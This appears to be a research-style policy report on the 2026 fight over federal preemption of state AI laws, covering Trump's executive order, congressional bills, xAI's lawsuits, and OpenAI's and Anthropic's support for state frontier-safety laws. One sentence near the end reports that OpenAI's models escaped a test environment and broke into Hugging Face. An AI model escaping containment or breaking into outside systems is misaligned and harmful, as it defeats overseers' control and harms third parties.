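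Four months after the December order, some tech lobbyists were still blaming it. They told Politico that it had needlessly politicized the issue and made a compromise harder. This was the same complaint as in December, and it may have come from some of the same people. Nu Wexler, a technology consultant who used to work at Google, Facebook and Twitter, said the "tech right" was used to operating by "brute force", through executive orders and super PACs, and that a bipartisan bill takes other skills.

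The members of Congress whom Politico quoted by name mostly gave other reasons. Gottheimer blamed Republican leaders for not renewing a bipartisan task force on AI. Lieu objected to the lack of federal standards. Many lawmakers were still angry about the attempt to push through the moratorium the previous summer, months before the order. Congress was also busy with a record-long partial government shutdown, immigration funding and military operations in Iran.

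Republicans could try again to put preemption in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. A Democratic staff member expected finding room in the next budget bill to be a "knife fight".

### Who could reach Trump: the order of May 2026

While the framework was stuck, the White House prepared another executive order, this one on AI and cybersecurity. It would have set up voluntary government testing of advanced models, and companies might have shared a model with officials for up to 90 days before releasing it. Trump planned to sign the order on May 21 with technology executives present, but he called off the signing hours beforehand.

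Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Sacks all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and that Thursday morning. Semafor reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three helped persuade the White House to stop. It also reported, citing only one unnamed person, that OpenAI supported the order.

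One of Axios' sources gave Trump himself more of the credit, saying he "just hates regulation" and that Sacks also "hated" the order. According to Kahn, Sacks feared that the voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Meta and xAI did not immediately respond to Axios' request for comment.

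The opponents won only a delay, since Trump signed an order on voluntary review of frontier models the following month. But the episode shows that some frontier developers could reach the president within hours and that their public statements may reveal little about what they tell him. There are no comparable reports that Musk, Zuckerberg or Altman called Trump about the December order in the days before he signed it.

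The May dispute may also help explain why the industry had trouble uniting behind a bill. Companies would have had to accept federal oversight of frontier models in any deal that traded it for preemption. OpenAI apparently would have accepted a voluntary version, while the heads of Meta and xAI reportedly helped block one.

People with knowledge of the matter told Semafor that the White House had given OpenAI a "green light" to seek AI regulation in the states, despite having threatened states that passed unwelcome laws. If that is right, OpenAI could pursue its preferred rules there while Congress was deadlocked, and had less to fear from the December order than the order's text suggests.

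### The bargain returns

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that was closer to the deal lost in December than the White House's framework was. The bill would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In exchange, it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

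The 269-page draft was called the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that it would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats still rejected it within hours. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

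The three-year limit was a concession to the states compared with the ten-year moratorium. The ban would also have covered fewer laws than the framework, since barring laws about developing models leaves states much freer to regulate how businesses use them. But laws about development matter most to a frontier developer, and the ban would very likely have covered SB 53.

In September, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a stricter bill. It would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models that it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays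 these terms from a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The senators had not published the text, so it was unclear which state laws the bill would override.

| Proposal | Federal rules for frontier developers | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March 2026 | No new duties, only consultation with security agencies | Preempts laws on AI development and others that impose undue burdens |
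| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Must address and disclose catastrophic risks, with audits twice a year | Three-year bar on laws targeting model development |
| Talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, September 2026 | Duty of care, with government power to block some models | Overrides state AI laws, with the scope unpublished |

The Senate proposal was far from the "minimally burdensome" standard in Trump's order. It was closer to Anthropic's mid-2026 proposal, and by September OpenAI was also calling for mandatory federal rules. On paper, two of the leading developers and senators from both parties agreed on the outline of a trade, though they could still disagree about every important detail, including who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

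The talks did not produce a bill before the November elections. Cruz had already canceled one markup, a committee session to amend and vote on a bill, to focus on child safety legislation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on September 15 that consensus was still hard to reach while Trump opposed regulation. The next day, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the elections.

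By September 29 the talks were at a standstill, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties did not yet agree on the bill. Any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress in January.

Trump and AI companies signed a White House accord on AI the same day. Its commitments are voluntary, so they cannot preempt state laws. It is unclear whether any of its terms concern state laws.

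No federal preemption bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, almost a year after the order. This alone doesn't prove the order did harm, because Congress had already failed twice without it. The order also led directly to the March framework, which gave legislators something to work from. But the proposals that came closest to a bipartisan deal added the frontier safety rules that the White House had left out. Their sponsors were returning to a trade that, according to Politico's sources, was already available in 2025. The order and the push for it probably made that trade somewhat harder to complete, by angering people whose votes or support it needed. Disagreements over federal standards were a bigger obstacle, and they would have existed without the order.

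Those disagreements will carry over into the next Congress if the lame-duck session doesn't produce a law. Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, that some members of the next Congress want strict AI regulation. Londono argued that the prospect of a presidential veto could push them toward lighter rules, which the institute would prefer. The prospect of a veto could also lead to another deadlock. Overriding one takes two-thirds of both chambers, so supporters of preemption will probably need federal rules that are strong enough to win Democratic votes but that Trump would still sign.

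## Lawsuits and withheld funds: which companies used or backed them

Under the order, federal officials could also sue states, withhold grants and reinterpret existing law without action by Congress. A company that supported these methods could help by bringing cases or telling agencies which state laws to target. Of the six frontier developers, only xAI is known to have gone to court. It sued three states in seven months, and the Justice Department joined one of the suits and filed a brief favorable to xAI in another.

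### What the agencies did with the order

The Justice Department had set up the AI Litigation Task Force by January 9, 2026, a day before its deadline, according to a CBS News report that the law firm Baker Botts cites in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026).

Other agencies were slower. On April 24, Axios reported in *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) that they had not completed or publicly announced any of the three tasks due on March 11: the Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws, its notice on broadband money and the FTC's policy statement. It is unclear whether Commerce has published its two documents since then. The trade group NetChoice was still asking for "public lists" of conflicting state laws at the end of July, which is weak evidence that Commerce had not yet produced one.

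The task force could sue without Commerce's list of onerous laws, but the FCC's 90-day period starts only when Commerce identifies them. The day after the signing, FCC chairman Brendan Carr announced that the commission would consider a federal disclosure standard (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). FedScoop reported that when asked about his authority to preempt state laws, Carr repeated the promise but said the commission was "open-minded on where that goes". It is unclear whether the proceeding ever opened.

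The FCC had already asked about state AI laws in September 2025, in an inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks. Section 253 of the Communications Act lets the commission override state rules that prevent anyone from offering a telecommunications service. Industry commenters urged the FCC to use that power broadly against state AI requirements, and states objected, according to PYMNTS. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and two allies argued that Congress had never given the FCC this authority. Comments in the inquiry are not necessarily responses to the executive order, which came later.

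| Tool | Deadline | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | January 10, 2026 | Created by January 9 |
| Commerce list of onerous laws | March 11, 2026 | Missed, with nothing announced by April 24 |
| Commerce notice on broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Missed, with nothing announced by April 24 |
| FTC policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Proposed on July 1, with no final version known |
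| FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Promised by the chairman in December 2025 |
| Conditions on other grants | None | Still only a possibility in March 2026 |

The last row is based on an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, which listed grant conditions among the measures that might follow. Later developments could have changed that, but no state is known to have lost money under the order.

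In November 2026 the Justice Department created a separate task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille (2026) in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. The order gave the Litigation Task Force only the job of challenging state AI laws.

### xAI against California's training-data law

xAI sued California on December 29, 2025, eighteen days after Trump signed the order. It challenged AB 2013, a 2024 law about the data that developers use to train generative AI. Developers whose systems are "publicly available to Californians for use" must post documentation about that data on their websites, as Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic explain in *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The law was due to take effect on January 1, so xAI had a reason to sue that week with or without the order.

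xAI argued that AB 2013 violates the Constitution because it compels speech, takes property without compensation and is too vague to follow, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He let xAI keep suing because California had declined to rule out enforcing the law against it. But he found the property claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. xAI needed to show that the information it would have to disclose was a trade secret, meaning that it was valuable because others did not know it.

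Bernal also wrote that xAI had demonstrated "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). A plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction generally has to show that it is likely to win, so a judge can take a claim seriously and still deny the injunction.

The compelled speech claim has the widest implications for other state laws. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. If a court treats a disclosure law like an order to voice an opinion, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive that test. But since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been more lenient about requirements to give customers plain facts about a product or service. For those, a state needs a reasonable purpose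 and must avoid imposing an undue burden. xAI therefore has a much better chance if judges treat a training-data summary as ordinary speech rather than as a factual product disclosure, like a nutrition label.

California told the appeals court that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, supported the state with a brief arguing for the lenient test, which it describes in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). In its view, the law helps people understand the systems they use and does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and a coalition of scholars and civil society groups also filed a brief for California.

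The law requires developers to publish only high-level summaries, which helps California on one half of the lenient test by keeping the burden low but hurts it on the other by limiting what consumers learn. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot, Grok, trained on a particular drawing. The illustrator may learn only where a dataset came from and when the company collected it. Courts don't require a disclosure to answer every question a consumer might have, so the limited benefit probably isn't enough to invalidate the law.

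xAI argued its appeal before the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit on November 18, 2026. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI, and AB 2013 stays in force in the meantime. The ruling could matter well beyond training data, because a broad win for xAI would give any developer a ready-made argument against SB 53's disclosure rules.

The order told Commerce to look for this kind of First Amendment problem, but xAI brought the claim without waiting for Commerce's list. The Justice Department did not intervene in the early months of the California case. It first intervened against a state AI law in Colorado.

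### The Justice Department joins xAI in Colorado

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado over the Colorado AI Act, the law the order had singled out. The act was due to take effect on June 30.

xAI objected that the law did not treat all discrimination alike. It exempted uses of AI that expand a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Suppose a hiring model rejected more women than men, although nobody had intended it to. The law could have required its developer to take precautions against that result, yet an employer could have used AI to favor some groups in recruitment for the sake of diversity. The company argued that Colorado was banning only the discrimination it disagreed with, in a passage of the complaint that NetChoice (2026) quotes.

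On April 24, the Justice Department moved to join the suit. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) called it the department's first intervention in a case against state AI regulation. The department used the same features of the law to argue that Colorado was violating the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee. It argued that a duty to prevent unintended differences between groups pushes developers to treat people differently by race or sex, and that the exemption openly permits them to do so.

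NetChoice pointed out that the department relied on the First and Fourteenth Amendments and avoided preemption arguments. The department also didn't use the dormant commerce clause, the theory that investors had promoted before the order. The order's catch-all for "otherwise unlawful" state laws covered the department's claims. Its choice of claims suggests that government lawyers thought Colorado's treatment of discrimination gave them a stronger case than the burden of many different state laws. But equal protection would be little use against SB 53 or AB 2013, which are about disclosure.

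Joining xAI's lawsuit may also have helped the federal government avoid a procedural problem. Ropes & Gray noted that the government must show a concrete stake in a case to sue a state. Judges might question that stake because, by the order's own account, no national AI standard exists. A company that faces penalties under a state law has a more obvious stake.

Colorado never enforced the original law. In May it adopted a narrower replacement, which drops mandatory bias audits and disclosures and takes effect in January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). This is the closest the order's litigation strategy has come to a victory, although no judge is known to have ruled the original law unconstitutional. It is unclear whether xAI's suit is still active.

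The lawsuit may have sped up the change, but Colorado officials were already trying to revise the act. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 expecting legislators to amend it, and in 2025 they postponed its start after failing to agree on how.

### Minnesota and the limits of a promise

xAI's third suit concerned a law against "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude or sexual images of real people. Minnesota's legislature passed the ban with 197 votes in favor and one against, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI sued on July 29, 2026, three days before the law took effect.

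xAI objected to the law's breadth but did not dispute that the state had an interest in curbing such images. It said the law covered images whose subjects had consented and did not protect companies that tried in good faith to stop users from making illegal ones, Fortune (2026) reported. In its motion, the company said the ban "punishes a large amount of innocuous and protected speech", according to MLex's *xAI seeks preliminary injunction against enforcement of Minnesota ban on 'nudification'* (2026).

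Minnesota's lawyers answered that the company had waited until the last minute and alleged only financial harm. They also pointed to Grok's record. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

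The Justice Department filed a "statement of interest" on August 18, which let it comment without becoming a party. It invoked the December order and argued that Minnesota defined intimate body parts more broadly than federal law does, so the ban would cover an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. The department also warned that excessive state measures could harm national and economic security. But it did not take a side on whether the judge should block the law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*.

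This filing is hard to reconcile with David Sacks's promise at the signing to leave state child safety laws alone, because Minnesota was defending its ban partly as a protection against child sexual abuse material. The department could reply that the ban also covers adults and that its filing criticized only the law's scope. Still, the filing shows that the order's exemptions gave states little protection.

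Judge Donovan Frank refused on July 31 to stop the law from taking effect. On September 4 he denied a preliminary injunction, partly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law's enactment to sue. He thought the company would have acted faster if it had truly feared irreparable harm, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Grok had already changed in the state by then, according to *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026).

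A federal appeals court sided with xAI and put the ban on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. It is unclear whether the court did this before or after Frank's September ruling, and whether the hold is still in place.

### What the suits suggest about xAI's view

Suing a state does not in itself express a view of the order, since companies could challenge state laws in federal court long before December 2025. Musk's social network, X, had sued Minnesota earlier that year over a law against deepfakes in elections. The order then instructed the Justice Department to look for such cases. Ropes & Gray had predicted that the order might embolden companies to sue in the hope of federal support. xAI's Colorado suit fits that prediction, although there is no evidence that the company and the department planned it together.

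The suits do not show that xAI opposes every state AI law. In August 2024, Musk wrote on X that California should probably pass SB 1047, the safety bill that OpenAI lobbied against. The laws xAI later challenged deal with training data, discrimination and sexual images, and none is a frontier safety law like SB 53. Two of them directly concerned Grok, so xAI may well have been defending its product more than advancing a theory about federal and state power. Whatever its motive, xAI was far more willing than its competitors to fight states openly while the administration did the same.

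### The FTC's proposal and who answered it

Other companies had their clearest chance to support one of the order's tools in July, when the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that secretly steer their models' answers toward ideological goals. The FTC argued that this could deceive consumers, and that a law like Colorado's, which it said coerces such changes, is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Both commissioners approved the proposal.

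Colorado had replaced its law two months earlier. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described the regulations at the center of the dispute as "already repealed", but *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (PPC Land, 2026) reported that the FTC was targeting the revised act. If the target was the original law, the FTC was mostly showing other states what to avoid.

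In a comment from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), state attorneys general disputed the premise that changing a model's output makes it less truthful. They argued that responsible businesses correct biases to make their products more accurate. For example, if a hiring model has learned to undervalue qualified applicants from one group, correcting it would make its rankings more accurate.

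NetChoice had applauded the order in December but had serious doubts about this part of it. In its July 31 comment, it called the proposal a "commendable step" but warned that a company relying on it would have no viable defense against a state, since the statement wouldn't bind courts. NetChoice also feared that the FTC would investigate a company for doing what a state requires, while the state could still punish the company for not doing it. It asked the FTC to protect companies that comply with state laws in good faith.

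NetChoice's other major concern was safety features. The draft did not treat a model's accidental errors as deception, but it could expose a company to a deception claim for deliberately programming its model to refuse dangerous requests. NetChoice wanted the FTC to exempt such safeguards entirely. The exemption would matter to any frontier developer whose models refuse, for instance, to help with cyberattacks. NetChoice also urged the FTC to send Congress a report identifying conflicting state mandates and recommending an express preemption law, so it still preferred legislation to relying on the order.

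ACT, a trade group for small technology companies, wanted the FTC to require evidence of a material misrepresentation in each case. The Consumer Technology Association, another trade group, filed its own comment, *CTA Comments on FTC AI Policy Statement* (2026).

NetChoice named xAI as a member in its comment and quoted the company's Colorado complaint approvingly. Google and Meta belonged to the group in 2024. But the comment includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent every member's views, so it does not count as a filing by any of them.

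### OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic

xAI was the only company to bring its three suits. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic did not sue alongside it, and that much is a matter of record. Whether any of them filed a brief on xAI's side is less clear. Anthropic would have had an obvious reason not to, because a broad ruling for xAI in California could endanger the mandatory disclosure it had supported in SB 53. OpenAI had less to lose, but it too had praised SB 53 in February 2026, while xAI's California case was pending.

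None of the five is known to have filed a comment with the FTC. This is weaker evidence than their absence from the lawsuits, because the press could easily have missed a filing in the FTC's public docket. A company might also have relied on a trade group instead, as several had done with the moratorium.

It is also unclear whether any of the companies asked the Commerce Department to put particular state laws on its list. The order did not require a public comment period for the list, so a company could have asked privately. Members of the House wrote to the department as it began its review, in a letter posted by the office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican. They agreed with Trump that a patchwork of burdensome state rules threatened American leadership in AI, but also recognized that general laws already protect consumers from many of AI's risks.

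## What the companies did about state laws and elections after the order

While xAI sued states over their AI laws, OpenAI and Anthropic supported new ones. Both backed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a stricter law in Illinois the following spring. Trade groups representing some of their competitors tried to stop the Illinois law.

### New York signs the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it. She signed it eight days after Trump signed the order, as *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026) noted for clients of the law firm Skadden. Hochul had agreed with legislators on changes that weakened the bill in ways that suited developers, so the signing was less defiant than its date makes it look.

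The June version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of the text with language modeled on California's SB 53. Legislators resisted, and the compromise used California's law as a base while keeping some stricter rules, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The compromise dropped the ban on risky releases, adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Hochul signed the June text on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and a bill with the changes followed on January 6, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

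In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors presented the law as a victory "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, said that the California and New York laws "should inspire Congress to build on them".

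Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology industry, welcomed the state law's alignment with California as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". Supporters of the order had used the same concern about a patchwork to argue against state laws.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the RAISE Act soon after the order, which threatened state laws of that kind. Neither is known to have mentioned the order when it did so. Their support doesn't show that they would have backed the June version, which banned risky releases and had much larger fines.

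### Two bills in Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic at first disagreed about what Illinois should do. In April 2026, OpenAI was backing SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). The protection would have covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and property damage above $1 billion, even if someone had used the model to build a biological or nuclear weapon, according to Munis's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026). Developers would have had to publish a safety plan, but the bill contained no way to enforce it.

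If a model helped someone make a biological weapon because its developer had carelessly skipped a safety test that its competitors ran, the victims could normally sue for negligence. Under SB 3444, they would also have had to show that the developer knowingly ignored a serious risk or meant to cause the harm. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law often does not require proof of fault for highly dangerous activities.

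Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state and local governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The company instead supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. That bill would also have made them liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

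OpenAI's support for SB 3444 drew strong criticism. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had also doubted the executive order's legal theories, called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", according to a Transformer article quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the bill's liability shield. Niedermeyer said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety, and that the company had been "silent" on the shield and had been misunderstood.

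That explanation is hard to accept in full. The shield was the bill's most important provision, and an OpenAI spokesperson had defended the bill's approach in comments to Wired in April. OpenAI had also asked the White House for "liability protections including preemption" in March 2025. The company probably did want some liability protection and gave it up because of the bad reaction.

OpenAI then joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, the successor to SB 3261. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes OpenAI calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws". The bill closely follows the California and New York laws but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. New York's sponsors had also wanted audits, but industry opposition defeated the requirement, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights'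 *Show Your Work* (2026).

The audit covers whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough or the model is safe. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, said a company could promise to do A, B, C and D, do all four, pass the audit and still release a risky model.

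Anthropic also helped shape the bill. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) lists it among those whose recommendations and requests led to the May amendments, along with Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments postponed a deadline from 2027 to 2028, added requirements for the safety frameworks and clarified that the bill created no civil liability. It is unclear which changes Anthropic requested. The clarification about civil liability suggests that the bill no longer included liability for harm to children, which was in the version Anthropic supported in April.

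The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, the House passed it unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its framework and audit duties start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Like SB 53, it prevents local governments from making their own AI rules.

### The opposition to SB 315

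NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315. In testimony on May 26, NetChoice (2026) called the audit rule "an impossible compliance burden" because nobody had established standards or certified auditors for frontier safety. A week later, it wrote to Pritzker asking him to veto the bill, arguing that companies could face millions of dollars in penalties for failing to do something impossible.

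The lack of standards is a real problem, which TechNet also raised. But the bill gave developers and auditors about a year and a half to prepare, and checking whether a company kept its own promises is easier than judging whether a model is safe. A bigger problem may be that some of those promises are too vague to audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points to a framework that says a company "may also solicit external expert input".

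Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, complained instead that the audits broke a principle "that we would have three states all following the same framework" in the first year of frontier legislation. He also expected start-ups with few or no lawyers to bear the cost. The $500 million revenue threshold largely addresses that concern for now, though Kudon argued that more companies would cross it as AI grows.

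Google, Meta and xAI did not immediately reply when NBC News asked about the bill, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. All three have belonged to NetChoice, so they plausibly shared some of its objections, but the letter is no better evidence of their individual views than NetChoice's praise for the order was.

| Bill | Main effect | OpenAI | Anthropic |
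|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Supported | Supported |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Shield from liability for catastrophes | Supported in April 2026, disavowed the shield in May | Opposed |
| Illinois SB 3261 | Safety and child protection plans, with liability for harm to children | No position known | Supported |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety frameworks, incident reports and yearly audits | Supported | Supported |
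| California SB 813, AB 1405, SB 1119 and AB 1864 | Risk assessments, standards for auditors, child safety and biological threats | Endorsed in September 2026 | No position known |

### How matching state laws could replace a federal one

OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism". Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that Congress should ideally set one national framework, but that until it does, states can create a "de facto national standard" by "passing laws that mirror one another".

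This can work because a developer that needs the same kind of safety framework for California, New York and Illinois can write one document for all three, and will probably follow it everywhere else. According to Dougherty, lawmakers estimated that the three states have about 20% of the US population but 40% of the country's AI market, so a company could hardly leave them to avoid their rules.

However, matching laws don't stop a state from adding requirements. Illinois required audits, and developers then had to meet that stricter rule even if the other two states never adopted it. By July, Lehane listed independent audits among the core elements that states should share, so the template had become more demanding within months. He also warned of "policy creep" and argued that states should leave highly technical reviews of models to federal experts, but OpenAI can't make a fourth state respect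 those limits.

OpenAI still wanted preemption, which would solve that problem for the company. In June, its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that Congress base a federal law on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Under the proposal, once the federal framework was in place, Congress would preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" but leave other subjects, such as youth protection and electricity policy, to the states.

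OpenAI was also offering more in return than in 2025, when it proposed voluntary testing. It now wanted the most capable models to undergo a mandatory evaluation by CAISI, the federal testing body, before public release. Under its proposal, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The company also wrote that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors", though it had backed SB 3444 less than two months earlier.

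The timing of preemption could matter as much as its terms. In a markup of OpenAI's proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that preemption could take effect quickly while the evaluation methods and certified assessors took years to develop. State laws would then be gone before their replacement worked. OpenAI's words "in place" might guard against this, depending on whether they mean that Congress has passed a framework or that CAISI can test models.

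The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, calls the strategy a backup after the administration struggled to get preemption through Congress. It argues that OpenAI's input helped water down the California and New York bills. Gizmodo accused AI companies of trying to "work the refs". The bills did get weaker in both states, but many companies lobbied on them, so it is hard to know how much of the change was due to OpenAI.

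OpenAI put more resources into this work in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new staff included a Republican who had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House. The company may have been preparing to take its approach beyond states run by Democrats.

On September 9, OpenAI endorsed four California bills that were awaiting Governor Newsom's decision, according to Forkast. Two dealt with risk assessments and auditors, and the other two covered child safety and biological threats. Forkast linked OpenAI's turn toward regulation to a July incident in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in may help explain the September endorsements, but it can't explain OpenAI's support for SB 315, which the company had endorsed in May.

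### The reported green light from the White House

OpenAI's strategy conflicted with the order as written. Semafor, citing unnamed people, reported that OpenAI had a "green light" from the White House, which would remove much of the conflict. Neither side seems to have confirmed this on the record.

If the report is right, OpenAI was not resisting the White House when it supported SB 315. But White House approval of this kind would have had no legal force, and the Justice Department could still have sued Illinois.

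In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that White House officials had contacted Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee about AI bills led by their party. People familiar with the talks described the contact as pressure to weaken or abandon the bills.

The White House may have objected to what was in those bills, or it may have had more influence over Republicans than over Pritzker. It may also have thought that matching laws OpenAI helped shape would be less harmful than whatever Illinois might otherwise pass. These are guesses, since the reports do not explain the difference.

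In general, the order does not seem to have discouraged state legislators much. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that by June they had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, including some by Republicans. Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of SB 315, dismissed Trump's threat: "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The White House gave no sign that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order, according to the AP article, which ABC News republished as *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). By then the Justice Department had joined xAI's suit against Colorado but had not brought its own case.

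### Money in the 2026 elections

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz back Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC network. In November 2025, days before the draft order leaked, the network made Alex Bores its first target. Bores, a New York assemblymember, sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

A month later, OpenAI supported the RAISE Act, so its president, Brockman, was helping to fund a campaign against the sponsor of a law the company endorsed. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since the network chose its target while the June version of the bill was still on Hochul's desk, and Brockman gives money in his own name. But a legislator in another state could reasonably wonder whether working with OpenAI on a bill offers any protection from the super PACs its president helps fund.

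The conflict remained in September. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, wrote that super PACs backed by Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz were spending heavily for a national framework that would override state rules, while Lehane promoted state laws. Stan argued that these positions are consistent when considered alongside OpenAI's request for mandatory federal rules, because what stays constant is "who holds the pen". This is a fair reading of OpenAI's own lobbying, but it fits Leading the Future less well, because that group has other donors and may not want the same federal rules as OpenAI.

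In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which opposes preemption without stronger federal safeguards. Because the company gave the money in its own name and explained its reasons, the gift is better evidence of Anthropic's policy than Brockman's donations are of OpenAI's.

Meta's spending on super PACs in state elections makes most sense if the company expected state legislatures to keep making AI law. It would have had less reason to care who won those seats if it had been confident that the order or Congress would soon stop states from doing so.

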